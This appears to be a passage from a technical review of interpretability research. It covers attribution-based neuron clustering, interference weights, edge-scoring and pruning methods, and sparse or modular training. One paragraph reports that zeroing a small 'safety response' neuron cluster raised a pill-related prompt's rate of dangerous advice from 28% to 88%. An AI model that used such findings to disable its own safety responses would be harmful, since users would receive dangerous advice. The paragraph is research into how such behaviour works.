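A language model can group the features by meaning. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), GPT-5 mini groups the 50 most influential features, assigns the others in batches of 50, and then refines the groups. It is instructed to separate features that represent a word from those that promote saying it, and to leave weakly related features ungrouped. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead groups features in Gemma-2-2B by their responses to short test prompts. It compares these groups with matched random controls but not with other clustering methods, and uses only questions that require two steps of factual recall.

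Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use attributions to measure similarity of role directly. Their units are MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron and prompt, they compute one vector with the contribution of every input token to the neuron and another with the neuron's contribution to each likely output. They take the cosine similarity between two neurons' input vectors and between their output vectors, set negative values to zero, and combine the two with a harmonic mean:

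$$S = \frac{2\,S_{\mathrm{in}}\,S_{\mathrm{out}}}{S_{\mathrm{in}} + S_{\mathrm{out}}} .$$

For similarities of 0.8 and 0.2, this gives 0.32 instead of the ordinary average of 0.5, so a strong edge requires both similar inputs and similar outputs. If two neurons respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions, the edge is zero. Arora and colleagues average the score over prompts where both neurons appear, then apply spectral clustering.

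On questions about state capitals, 0.0% of pairs within their 64 clusters had entirely opposite effects on the output, compared with 10.3% when they applied a standard clustering method to the raw vectors. The 64 clusters were not sharply separated, however. Their silhouette score was 0.19, where 1 would mean perfectly distinct clusters and about 0 would mean overlapping ones.

Ablation showed that some clusters had the expected function. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model normally answered "Austin" with probability 96.5%. Setting a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" to zero reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. When a cluster for naming capital cities was removed, the model answered "Texas" with probability 93.4%. Most other clusters had little effect when removed alone.

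Arora and colleagues also clustered neurons over 150 versions of a prompt that sometimes gets the model to give dangerous advice about pills. The original version succeeded in 28% of samples. Setting one cluster of 13 neurons to zero raised this to 88%, which fits its label as a safety response to the word "pills", though the share of incoherent answers also rose from 5% to 21%. Another cluster, labelled "medication safety deflection", was more active in versions that produced fewer harmful answers. Removing it reduced harmful answers to zero, the opposite of what its label and activity suggested. So even when attributions group neurons that affect the same behaviour, they can be misleading about what the group does.

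## A one-layer language model with every connection scored

Ameisen and colleagues attributed many of 18L's large virtual weights to interference, but they did not measure how those weights affected the model's predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured this in a one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published on Transformer Circuits Thread. They estimated how much each virtual weight changes the output and, for a sample of weights, measured whether the change makes predictions better or worse. This is the most direct test so far of whether large weights are important.

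### A toy model with known connections

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, had first tried the idea on a network whose correct connections they knew. They started from a target function with 128 inputs and 128 outputs,

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where every entry of $v$ is $-0.1$. The matrix $A$ has eight separate blocks of 16 features, and about 10% of the entries inside a block are non-zero. Only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are therefore real. They then trained a second network to imitate this function while squeezing the inputs through 16 dimensions:

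$$h = W_{\text{down}}\,x, \qquad \hat y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}\,h + b).$$

The virtual weights are the entries of $W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$. There are 16,384 of them, but the two matrices contain only 4,096 parameters, so they cannot all vary independently. Many virtual weights that should be zero are not, and some of these are as large as the real ones, so a cutoff on size cannot separate the two groups.

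Olah and colleagues considered two definitions of interference. The first is the difference between a weight's actual value and its ideal value. The second counts a weight as interference if deleting it does not raise the loss (the prediction error that training reduces). Turner and colleagues use the second because nobody knows the ideal weights of a language model.

The note also tested substitutes that take less compute than deleting each weight, including the weight's size, ERA and TWERA. They looked considerably better when judged by how much of the total effect on the loss they captured than by how many real weights they found. Olah and colleagues asked readers to treat all of this as preliminary. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) did reproduce the main behaviour, but only by leaving $W_{\text{down}}$ untrained.

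Arora, Acharya and colleagues also learned a ranking of the weights by gradient descent. Each training step keeps a random number of the top-ranked weights, suppresses the rest, and adjusts the ranking to lower the loss. This ranking identified the important weights far better than the scores that take little compute. Keeping only its highest-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping all of them, so the interference in this toy model was harmful.

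### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million weights

The language model has a residual stream of 256 dimensions, four attention heads, 1,024 ReLU neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. Turner and colleagues trained it on about 98 million tokens, mostly English text and code. It has no normalization layers, so each linear route between two units is a fixed product of matrices.

A transcoder's 4,096 features replace the neurons. The other units are the 4,096 input tokens, the 1,024 positions and the 4,096 logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. As in the Haiku graphs, adding the transcoder's error back makes the output match the original model's exactly.

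The virtual weights fall into six families. In the table, "inputs" means tokens and positions. Each route through attention has a separate set of weights for each of the four heads.

| Family | Number of weights |
|---|---|
| Inputs to logits | 21.0 million |
| Inputs to features | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | 16.8 million |
| Inputs through attention to logits | 83.9 million |
| Inputs through attention to features | 83.9 million |
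| Pairs of inputs, in a head's query-key comparison | 104.9 million |

The total is about 331 million, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

### Magnitude, effectiveness and helpfulness

The simplest score is magnitude, the absolute value of the weight. Effectiveness estimates how much the output probabilities would change if the weight were gone. It is a second-order approximation to the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

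$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists how much the weight adds to each logit, and the variance is over the vocabulary, using the model's own probabilities $p$. Adding the same amount to every logit gives a variance of zero, as it should, because the probabilities stay the same. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to a single logit $j$, the formula becomes

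$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big].$$

An effective weight therefore needs some size, a source that is active, and a target token that is plausible but not certain when the source is active.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is deleted. For the same kind of weight it is

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf 1(j = t)\Big],$$

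where $t$ is the token that actually comes next. A positive value means the weight improves predictions.

In an invented example, two weights come from the same input token, with $s = 1$. The first has size 2 and promotes a continuation that the model gives a probability of 0.001. The second has size 1 and promotes a continuation with a probability of 0.2. Their effectiveness is 0.002 and 0.08, so the smaller weight is 40 times as effective. If the second continuation comes next 20% of the time, the weight's helpfulness is $-0.135 + 0.2 = 0.065$ nats. If the first continuation never comes next, the second term of the formula is zero and the weight's helpfulness is $-0.0009$ nats, and it would be negative for a positive weight of any size.

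For the second weight, the model's probability is correct. When all the model's probabilities are correct, helpfulness equals the exact KL divergence, which is never negative, so a weight can be harmful only where the model's probabilities are wrong. This helps explain why very effective weights are mostly helpful in a well-trained model. A harmful weight with that much influence would cause large errors, which training would tend to correct.

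Both scores also avoid two problems with earlier edges. Rescaling a feature leaves them unchanged, whether the feature is the source or the target, because they measure effects on the output. And effectiveness can detect inhibition. For weights into features, Turner and colleagues compute the change in the feature's activation directly instead of using a gradient:

$$\Delta f = f - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - sw),$$

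where $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the feature's total input. In the earlier invented example, a cooking feature kept a game-name feature off, and TWERA gave that connection a score of zero. Suppose the game-name feature's other inputs add up to 5, above its threshold of 3.5, and the cooking feature lowers the total to 1. Without that weight, the game-name feature would have an activation of 5, so $\Delta f = 0 - 5 = -5$, and the inhibition gets credit.

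Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for all 331 million weights, using about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes little compute only for weights into logits, and measuring it requires a great deal of data because one weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The researchers therefore measured it for selected examples and random samples.

### A large weight that only does harm

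In one training text, the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE". The direct route from the current token and position gives its highest score to " Mrs", the attention route to "ely", and the MLP route to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it scores fairly well on all three.

The largest direct weight from "IN" to any logit is the one to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. It does little damage because the other routes lower the logit for "utions", and its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other plausible continuations in capitals.

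Turner and colleagues know of no earlier case where anyone identified such a weight in a trained transformer by its effect on the training loss. The example is especially convincing because the connection runs between two ordinary tokens, so a badly learned feature can't explain its oddness.

Large weights can be informative. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest positive weights connect to the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters, and these connections are quite helpful. The strongest negative weights suppress tokens in Latin script, such as " European". Sorting by effectiveness instead gives similar results. *Circuit Insights* (2025) also reports that many of the strongest weights between features are meaningful. On the prompt "The team completed all", two strong weight connections into one feature also appeared in the attribution graph, although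 the token "all" contributed slightly more than either.

A feature for the ends of words in European languages, especially French, falls in between. Its largest weights point to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking by effectiveness moves these weights down the list, but harmful weights remain mixed with the helpful ones near the top.

The size of a weight can also be a poor guide to how a feature works. One feature is active on line breaks within repeated declarations in computer code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, and the weight from the line break itself is small. The position weights have almost no effect because the direct and attention routes carry opposite position signals that nearly cancel. The most effective weights are negative ones from other whitespace tokens. Attention carries a signal that the text is code at both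 line breaks and other whitespace, and the negative weights stop the feature from responding to anything but the line break.

The magnitudes of the weights from "IN" to the logits are approximately normally distributed, with a median about a third of the maximum. Their effectiveness varies by ten orders of magnitude, with a median about 10,000 times smaller than the maximum. A small number of connections therefore stand out by effectiveness, while many look similarly strong by magnitude.

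### Removing the weakest connections

To test the scores on the whole model, Turner and colleagues deleted weights from least to most effective and measured the loss on new text. Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.0001 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.011, and removing 85% raised it by 0.070. An increase of 0.070 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 7% lower. Deleting weights by magnitude was far worse at every level of pruning. It was also worse within every family of weights except the negative weights from features to logits.

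Pruning 85% of the graph's weights still leaves about 50 million, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1% brings the count close to the original's but seriously damages the model.

Compression researchers have compared similar scores on the ordinary parameters of larger models. Wanda, a popular pruning method, multiplies a weight's size by the typical size of its input, so its score closely resembles a basic interaction edge. With half of Llama-2-7B's weights removed, *AWP* (2025) reports a perplexity of 14.89 for pruning by magnitude and 6.48 for Wanda. With 60% removed, the perplexities are about 4,000 and 10.09. *F-WANDA* (2026) adds Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a weight. At 50% pruning, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.9% on the knowledge test MMLU when pruned by magnitude (guessing gives 25%),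 41.5% with Wanda and 43.1% with the Fisher version, so most of the gain came from taking activations into account.

Sensitivity is a poor guide without size. Berman, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Pruning for Neural Architectures using Fisher Information Distances*, compared the scores on two small networks and two image datasets. Fisher information alone did worse than magnitude in three of the four combinations. Scores based on the product

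$$|w|\sqrt{I_w},$$

where $I_w$ is the weight's Fisher information, beat both in all four. For a virtual weight into a logit, effectiveness is exactly half the square of this product, so the two give the same ranking. Magnitude is half of a good score, and what it lacks is how much the output depends on the connection.

The advantage over magnitude doesn't always hold. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) pruned half of Llama 3.2 1B and got a perplexity of 2,583 with magnitude and 53.1 with Wanda. But in Gemma 3 1B, magnitude did better at 20%, 30% and 40% pruning. At 20%, its perplexity was 93.8, compared with 286 for Wanda. Their magnitude method uses one cutoff for the whole model, while Wanda ranks weights separately within each row of a matrix, so the results reflect this difference as well as the difference between the scores.

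### Why a better score may not be enough

Effectiveness removes a lot of interference but does not isolate the useful weights. In a sample of 1,111 weights chosen to cover the whole range, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss and the most effective were all helpful. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed across a broad range in between. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

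*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) describes a related problem with ranking ordinary weights by the absolute value of their attributions. The ranking ignores sign, so the top-ranked weights can push the output in opposite directions. Deleting the top 10,000 still raised the loss more than deleting random weights from the same matrices in 16 of 18 conditions.

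Even a perfect measure of helpfulness would leave a dense graph. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, about 13% had no effect, and nearly 40% were harmful. The harmful weights were weak, and the total helpfulness of the helpful weights was about 13 times the total damage from the harmful ones. Many of the helpful weights also had little effect. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, but keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates come from deleting weights one at a time and ignore how deletions interact.

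Turner and colleagues conclude that choosing a better basis, or set of units, matters more than improving the score. They suggest units for languages or parts of speech, for example. If one unit could represent all word endings, a single connection to a unit for word beginnings might replace thousands of connections between tokens. They note that some of their transcoder features respond to several unrelated things, and the attention heads probably do too.

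The learned ranking of Arora, Acharya and colleagues is the main evidence that a better score could still help. It accounts for interactions between weights, which deleting one weight at a time does not. But it has successfully sorted interference only in a toy model with 16,384 virtual weights, and a much larger graph might be just as dense when ranked this way.

It is also unclear which units would be better. Neurons are more attractive now than when researchers turned to transcoders, since Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects compression of this kind in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If that is correct, using neurons would avoid the transcoder's errors but would not remove the source of the interference. The connection from "IN" to "utions",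 for example, does not involve the MLP. Another option is to train a model from the start to have mostly zero weights, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025).

### What the scores mean for clustering

Turner and colleagues' results show that much of the edge strength in a graph based on weight magnitudes is irrelevant. If the weights throughout the model are roughly normally distributed, the smallest 70% account for about 42% of the total magnitude. The least effective 70% must account for at least as much, and the model hardly needs them. A clustering algorithm would give these edges the same importance as equally large edges that the model relies on. Turner and colleagues scored edges but did not cluster them, so their results do not show that using effectiveness would produce better clusters.

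How much this distorts the clusters depends on how the interference is arranged. Random interference would mostly blur them, because modularity already subtracts the edge weight expected by chance. Structured interference is a bigger problem because tokens with similar vectors in the residual stream have similar virtual weights, including the useless ones, and an algorithm could group them for that reason. In their simpler toy models, Olah and colleagues found that interference became more structured with longer training.

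These results do not rule out weight edges between larger units. In Wang's graph of attention heads, a community of heads mattered for copying. Each edge between two heads combines many individual connections, and Wang kept only the pairs that stood out from similar ones. Combining connections and filtering pairs may both reduce interference, but neither study tested this.

More accurate edges do not guarantee clusters either. A helpful connection can run between two capabilities as easily as within one, and a graph with tens of millions of them may have no clean divisions. Effectiveness, like ERA, is low for connections that matter only for a rare capability. A one-layer model also has no connections between MLP features, which a deeper model would need for many of its capabilities.

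The model would still suit a direct comparison, because every edge has both a magnitude and an effectiveness score. A researcher could cluster the same units twice, once by each score, and check the results against known groups of tokens, such as those in Chinese or Arabic script. Ablating each cluster would show whether the model can no longer predict that kind of text but can still predict the rest.

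## Training a network to have few weights or few interactions

The edge scores in the previous sections are meant to separate useful connections from useless ones in a trained model. Training can instead discourage useless connections from the start. If a network had only the weights it needed, a large weight would nearly always matter on real data, so weight edges and interaction edges would mostly agree.

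### Rewarding weight inside preset clusters

Filan and colleagues had already trained MLPs with a penalty on poor clusterability, at little cost in accuracy. Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), in *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability*, used a simpler penalty, which fixes the clusters first and then rewards the network for keeping its weight inside them. In the version by Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, the score for a weight matrix is

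$$C = \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,\mathbf 1(i \text{ and } j \text{ in the same cluster})}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2} .$$

Training minimises the usual prediction error minus $\lambda C$ for each matrix, with $\lambda = 40$. The 2024 formula adds up the weights without squaring them, so positive and negative weights can cancel.

With $k$ equal clusters, the chance level of $C$ is $1/k$, and ordinary networks barely exceed it. Splitting a layer of a CIFAR-10 network into two clusters gave a $C$ of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Golechha and colleagues also clustered neurons by the similarity of their weight gradients during training. This gave somewhat better clusters, but their scores were still not far above chance.

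Networks trained with the penalty score far higher. In 2024, a CIFAR-10 network with four clusters scored 0.99 and performed about as well as the original. In 2025, a one-layer transformer fully solved modular addition, and all its components became completely clusterable. The 2024 networks trained normally for one epoch before spectral clustering chose the clusters. The 2025 networks used equal blocks of neighbouring neurons instead, because better starting clusters gave no lasting advantage.

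The evidence that these clusters specialise is weak. In 2024, Golechha and colleagues reported that a single cluster could recognise certain image classes almost completely with all the others set to zero. In 2025, after testing language models too, they concluded that the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected". A Gemma model trained for modularity on chemistry questions performed worse, and its clusters did not specialise in different kinds of question.

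Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small with four clusters on Wikipedia text, and the clusters seemed to specialise to some extent. They checked which clusters could make each correct prediction alone. When any cluster of the modular model succeeded, usually only one or two did, whereas in an ordinary model three or four often did. But for about 80% of the samples, no single cluster of the modular model could make the correct prediction, a much higher share than in the ordinary model. Fewer clusters may therefore succeed on each sample simply because each cluster is less capable.

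The modular networks had smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues pruned the CIFAR-10 networks separately for each image class, and the ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average than the modular network's. On MNIST, the difference ranged from 8% to 68% across the ten digits. They argue that the CIFAR-10 result cannot come just from deleting connections between clusters, because those make up less than 0.4% of the network. However, the circuits were about 1% of the network or less, so losing those connections could explain much of the difference.

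### Satisfying the penalty by rescaling

A high score does not guarantee that the clusters are separate. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an incoming edge of 1 from its own cluster and an outgoing edge of 1 to another cluster. By squared weights, half of the total is inside the cluster, so the score is 0.5. If we multiply the incoming weight by 3 and divide the outgoing weight by 3, the score becomes

$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + (1/3)^2} = 0.988 .$$

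The network still computes the same function, and the neuron affects the other cluster exactly as much as before.

The actual penalty scores each matrix separately, but with a second neuron, rescaling can still raise the scores. Suppose the second neuron has an incoming edge from another cluster and an outgoing edge within its own, both of weight 1. Each matrix then contains one edge within a cluster and one between clusters, and scores 0.5. We rescale the first neuron as before, then divide the second neuron's incoming weight by 3 and multiply its outgoing weight by 3. Both matrices now score 0.988.

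Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights, discourages this rescaling but may not prevent it. In the two-neuron network, rescaling raises the sum from 4 to 18.2. If weight decay adds 0.01 times this sum to the loss, the penalty rises by about 0.14. With $\lambda = 40$, the reward for the higher scores is about 39, so rescaling still lowers the total loss. Weight decay could be more effective in a large network, because the penalty grows with the total squared weight while each matrix's score cannot exceed 1.

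Resetting the length of each neuron's incoming weights after every training step, as Filan did, would remove the neuron's freedom to rescale. Golechha and colleagues' listed settings for their 2024 networks include neither this reset nor weight decay, and it is unclear how much of the 0.99 comes from rescaling. One could find out by deleting every weight between clusters. Accuracy should fall sharply if those weights look small only because of rescaling.

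GPT-2's GELU neurons do not allow this rescaling, but training can still shrink the MLP input weights and increase layer normalization's gains to compensate. Doing so for residual-stream dimensions whose weights mostly cross between clusters would raise the score without changing the output. Golechha and colleagues found that GPT-2's MLP input matrices could become more clusterable than its output matrices in every layer but the first. Shifting scale into the gains might contribute to this difference, though nobody appears to have tested that.

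### Holding most weights at zero

A weight of exactly zero is better evidence that an edge is absent than a small weight is, because rescaling a neuron cannot turn one into the other. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each location to be nonzero.

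The units here are smaller than attention heads. A unit is a single neuron, one channel inside a head, or one dimension of the residual stream where a block reads or writes. An edge is any nonzero weight between two units. The graph does not depend on the scale of the neurons, although scale can affect which weights are nonzero after training, because the method keeps the largest weights.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that still performed the task well. The mask kept some units and fixed the others at their average activation over the training data. Circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer edges than those in an ordinary, dense model with the same overall prediction error. Removing only the circuit's units from the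 sparse model severely damaged performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has just 12 units and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. Gao and colleagues used another circuit, which counts brackets, to predict when the model would fail. The model tracks nesting by averaging a signal for open brackets over the text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for the explanation than a low error on the task, because these lists weren't used to find the circuit.

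Sparse weights bring the two definitions closer together, but a weight edge still does not show when the model uses it. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 edges, and the task uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues think one could trace this circuit without data from the task. They are less hopeful about bracket counting, where six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network and the parts left out of the explanation have another 1,217.

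A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights and found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones had an understandable role, far more than in dense models. But understandable edges need not form clusters. For example, each unit in a ring has only two edges, but the ring has no natural place to cut. Gao and colleagues extracted circuits for chosen tasks and did not cluster the whole graph. Doing so would again require comparing the result with random graphs.

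Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but raises its prediction error. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and lower prediction error, but Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. They do not expect the method to produce models that compete with the best dense ones.

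They also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quote and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a string with the other type of quote. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. These are early results for two tasks in a four-layer model.

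### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, which looked understandable. The size difference was clear on two of three tasks, but on the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. Drori also found that the circuits often did not work the way the complete model did.

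One test of pruning used a nonsensical task, in which the pruned model had to complete prompts such as "when leo went to the woods," with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. There is no reason to expect the original model to do this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 units. A small, accurate circuit is therefore weak evidence that the original model performs the task that way.

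Some parts also changed their function after pruning. One head attended strongly to the name in the original model but equally to every token in the pruned model. It still worked because the remaining units carried almost no signal except at names. One unit distinguished questions from statements only in the pruned model.

The pruned circuits could also behave differently from the complete model on new inputs. Drori used prompts such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged", where the correct continuation is "her". The two people in the training prompts always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the required accuracy, and many of those had learned this shortcut. When both people had the same gender, these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero. The complete model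 was correct on 81% of these same-gender prompts, so it could not have been relying on the shortcut.

Part of the problem may be layer normalization. Removing units makes the residual stream smaller, so the final normalization scales up whatever remains, and a weak signal can determine the answer. When Drori held the normalization factors at their original values, the circuits became much larger. They generalized better in one model but worse in another, so holding the factors constant does not solve the problem.

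Drori's circuits also differ from OpenAI's because Drori set removed units to zero instead of their average. This usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, though the circuit for matching a pronoun would have needed about 100 more units. A commenter who had run similar experiments had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits, but called the evidence that units changed their behaviour "very crisp". Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits would fail a stricter test, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with values it takes on other text.

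Drori's criticism applies to the pruning, not to sparse training. The same risk exists whenever a researcher searches a large graph for a small circuit with the right output. One of the researchers behind parameter decomposition replied that the search can remove important units whose effects cancel in the complete model. Suppose three units add 1, 4 and $-4$ to the score for an answer, for a total of 1. Keeping only the third gives $-4$, so the pruned model confidently gives the opposite answer.

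The reply suggests letting an adversary decide which of the removed units to restore. If the proposed circuit is the third unit, the adversary restores the other two, the total returns to 1, and the circuit fails. A circuit with only the first unit has the correct total but also fails, because the adversary can restore just the third and get $-3$. Only a circuit with all three units passes. Without restrictions, the adversary could break even a faithful circuit by exploiting noise, so it must use one plan for a whole batch of inputs. This test gives larger circuits, but a circuit cannot pass it through a lucky choice of removals.

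### Features with few interactions

Another option is to leave the model alone and train features that have few connections to one another. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on the input $x$ of an MLP block and another on its output $y$. The training loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x) + \mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y) + \frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| ,$$

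where the first two terms measure how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct the activations and $J_{ij}$ is the gradient of output feature $i$ with respect to input feature $j$. This penalises interactions directly, and no weight has to be zero.

With 32,000 features on each side, $J$ has about a billion entries for every token. But only $k = 32$ features on each side are active at a time, so the method needs just the 1,024 gradients between them. Farnik and colleagues derived a fast formula for these gradients, and training a pair of autoencoders with this method took about as long as training two ordinary ones.

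In Pythia models of up to 410 million parameters, the method greatly reduced the number of large gradients. The features remained about as interpretable as ordinary ones, and reconstruction was only slightly worse at a suitable $\lambda$. The gradients also predicted the effects of larger changes well. When Farnik and colleagues lowered an input feature's activation by 1, from a typical value of 2.5, the output feature changed by almost exactly the predicted amount in 97.7% of pairs. Flat regions are therefore rarely a problem among active features. But the method ignores inactive features, so it still misses the effect of an input feature that keeps an output feature switched off.

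Farnik and colleagues applied the method to a model with random weights, a control that many clustering studies lack. The gradients were considerably sparser in the trained model, and the penalty had a larger effect there. This suggests that the sparse interactions partly reflect something the model learned.

The penalty also depends on how the features are scaled. If we halve every output feature's activation and double its writing vector, the reconstruction stays the same but every gradient is halved, so the penalty falls even though no connection has disappeared. Fixing the length of the writing vectors, a common step in training sparse autoencoders, prevents this. Without that step, a lower penalty or fewer gradients above a fixed threshold wouldn't prove that the features interact less.

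These connections can differ from token to token, and the method covers one MLP block at a time. In an earlier project, *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* (2025), Drori tried to find a single sparse graph for a whole model. The features come from cross-layer transcoders and from autoencoders on the attention outputs. For each virtual weight between two features, training also learns whether to keep it or replace it with zero:

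$$\tilde V_{ij} = m_{ij} V_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} \in \{0, 1\} .$$

The sparse network has to reproduce the original model's activations, and each weight it keeps adds to the loss. A kept connection is the same on every input, like a weight edge, but training keeps it only if it helps reproduce the activations on data. In principle, this removes interference weights and keeps inhibitory weights, which TWERA can miss. Rescaling a feature doesn't change which connections exist.

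The results on Pythia-70m were less convincing than the design. Reconstruction improved as Drori allowed more connections, and many connections made sense. For example, a feature for capitalised words after "of" received input from features for "of". But that feature had 169 incoming connections, most of them from features for "of" in different contexts, because training had not found a single feature for the word. Drori expected clear gains in understanding only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature, and did not check whether the method was better than taking the largest virtual weights between ordinary features. The sparse network also uses the original model's attention weights, so it does not explain them.

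Many of the transcoder features never became active, which makes it harder to judge how sparse the graph is. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for connections between sparse autoencoders, warns that adding inactive features makes a graph look sparser when sparsity is measured as a fraction of possible connections. Counting the total number of connections instead favours a small set of densely connected features. Drori counted connections per active feature, so inactive features did not make the graph look sparser.

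A sparse graph of features can also misrepresent the model's computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests transcoders on a small logical network whose true circuit is known. The transcoders could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same output. The Copenhagen features in Haiku's attribution graph may be an example in a real language model. Drori tries to limit such errors by also training each set of features to reconstruct the original activations directly, but the connections between features may still differ from the model's own.

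### Parameter decomposition

To find simple parts in the weights of an existing model, parameter decomposition writes each matrix as a sum of components, $W = \sum_c P_c$, and trains the components so that as few as possible matter on any given input. A component has low causal importance on an input if removing it hardly changes the output. The components come from the weights, but their importance comes from data and can change from one input to the next. Rescaling a neuron also rescales its part of every component, so removing a component still has the same effect. The first version used attributions to judge importance. According to the researcher who replied to Drori, the team then switched to removing random sets of unimportant components during training, and later to sets chosen by an adversary, because simple ablations can misidentify what causes the output. The same researcher reports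 seeing problems like Drori's when pruning graphs built from these components, so even components trained this way need a strict test before anyone treats a small group of them as a capability.
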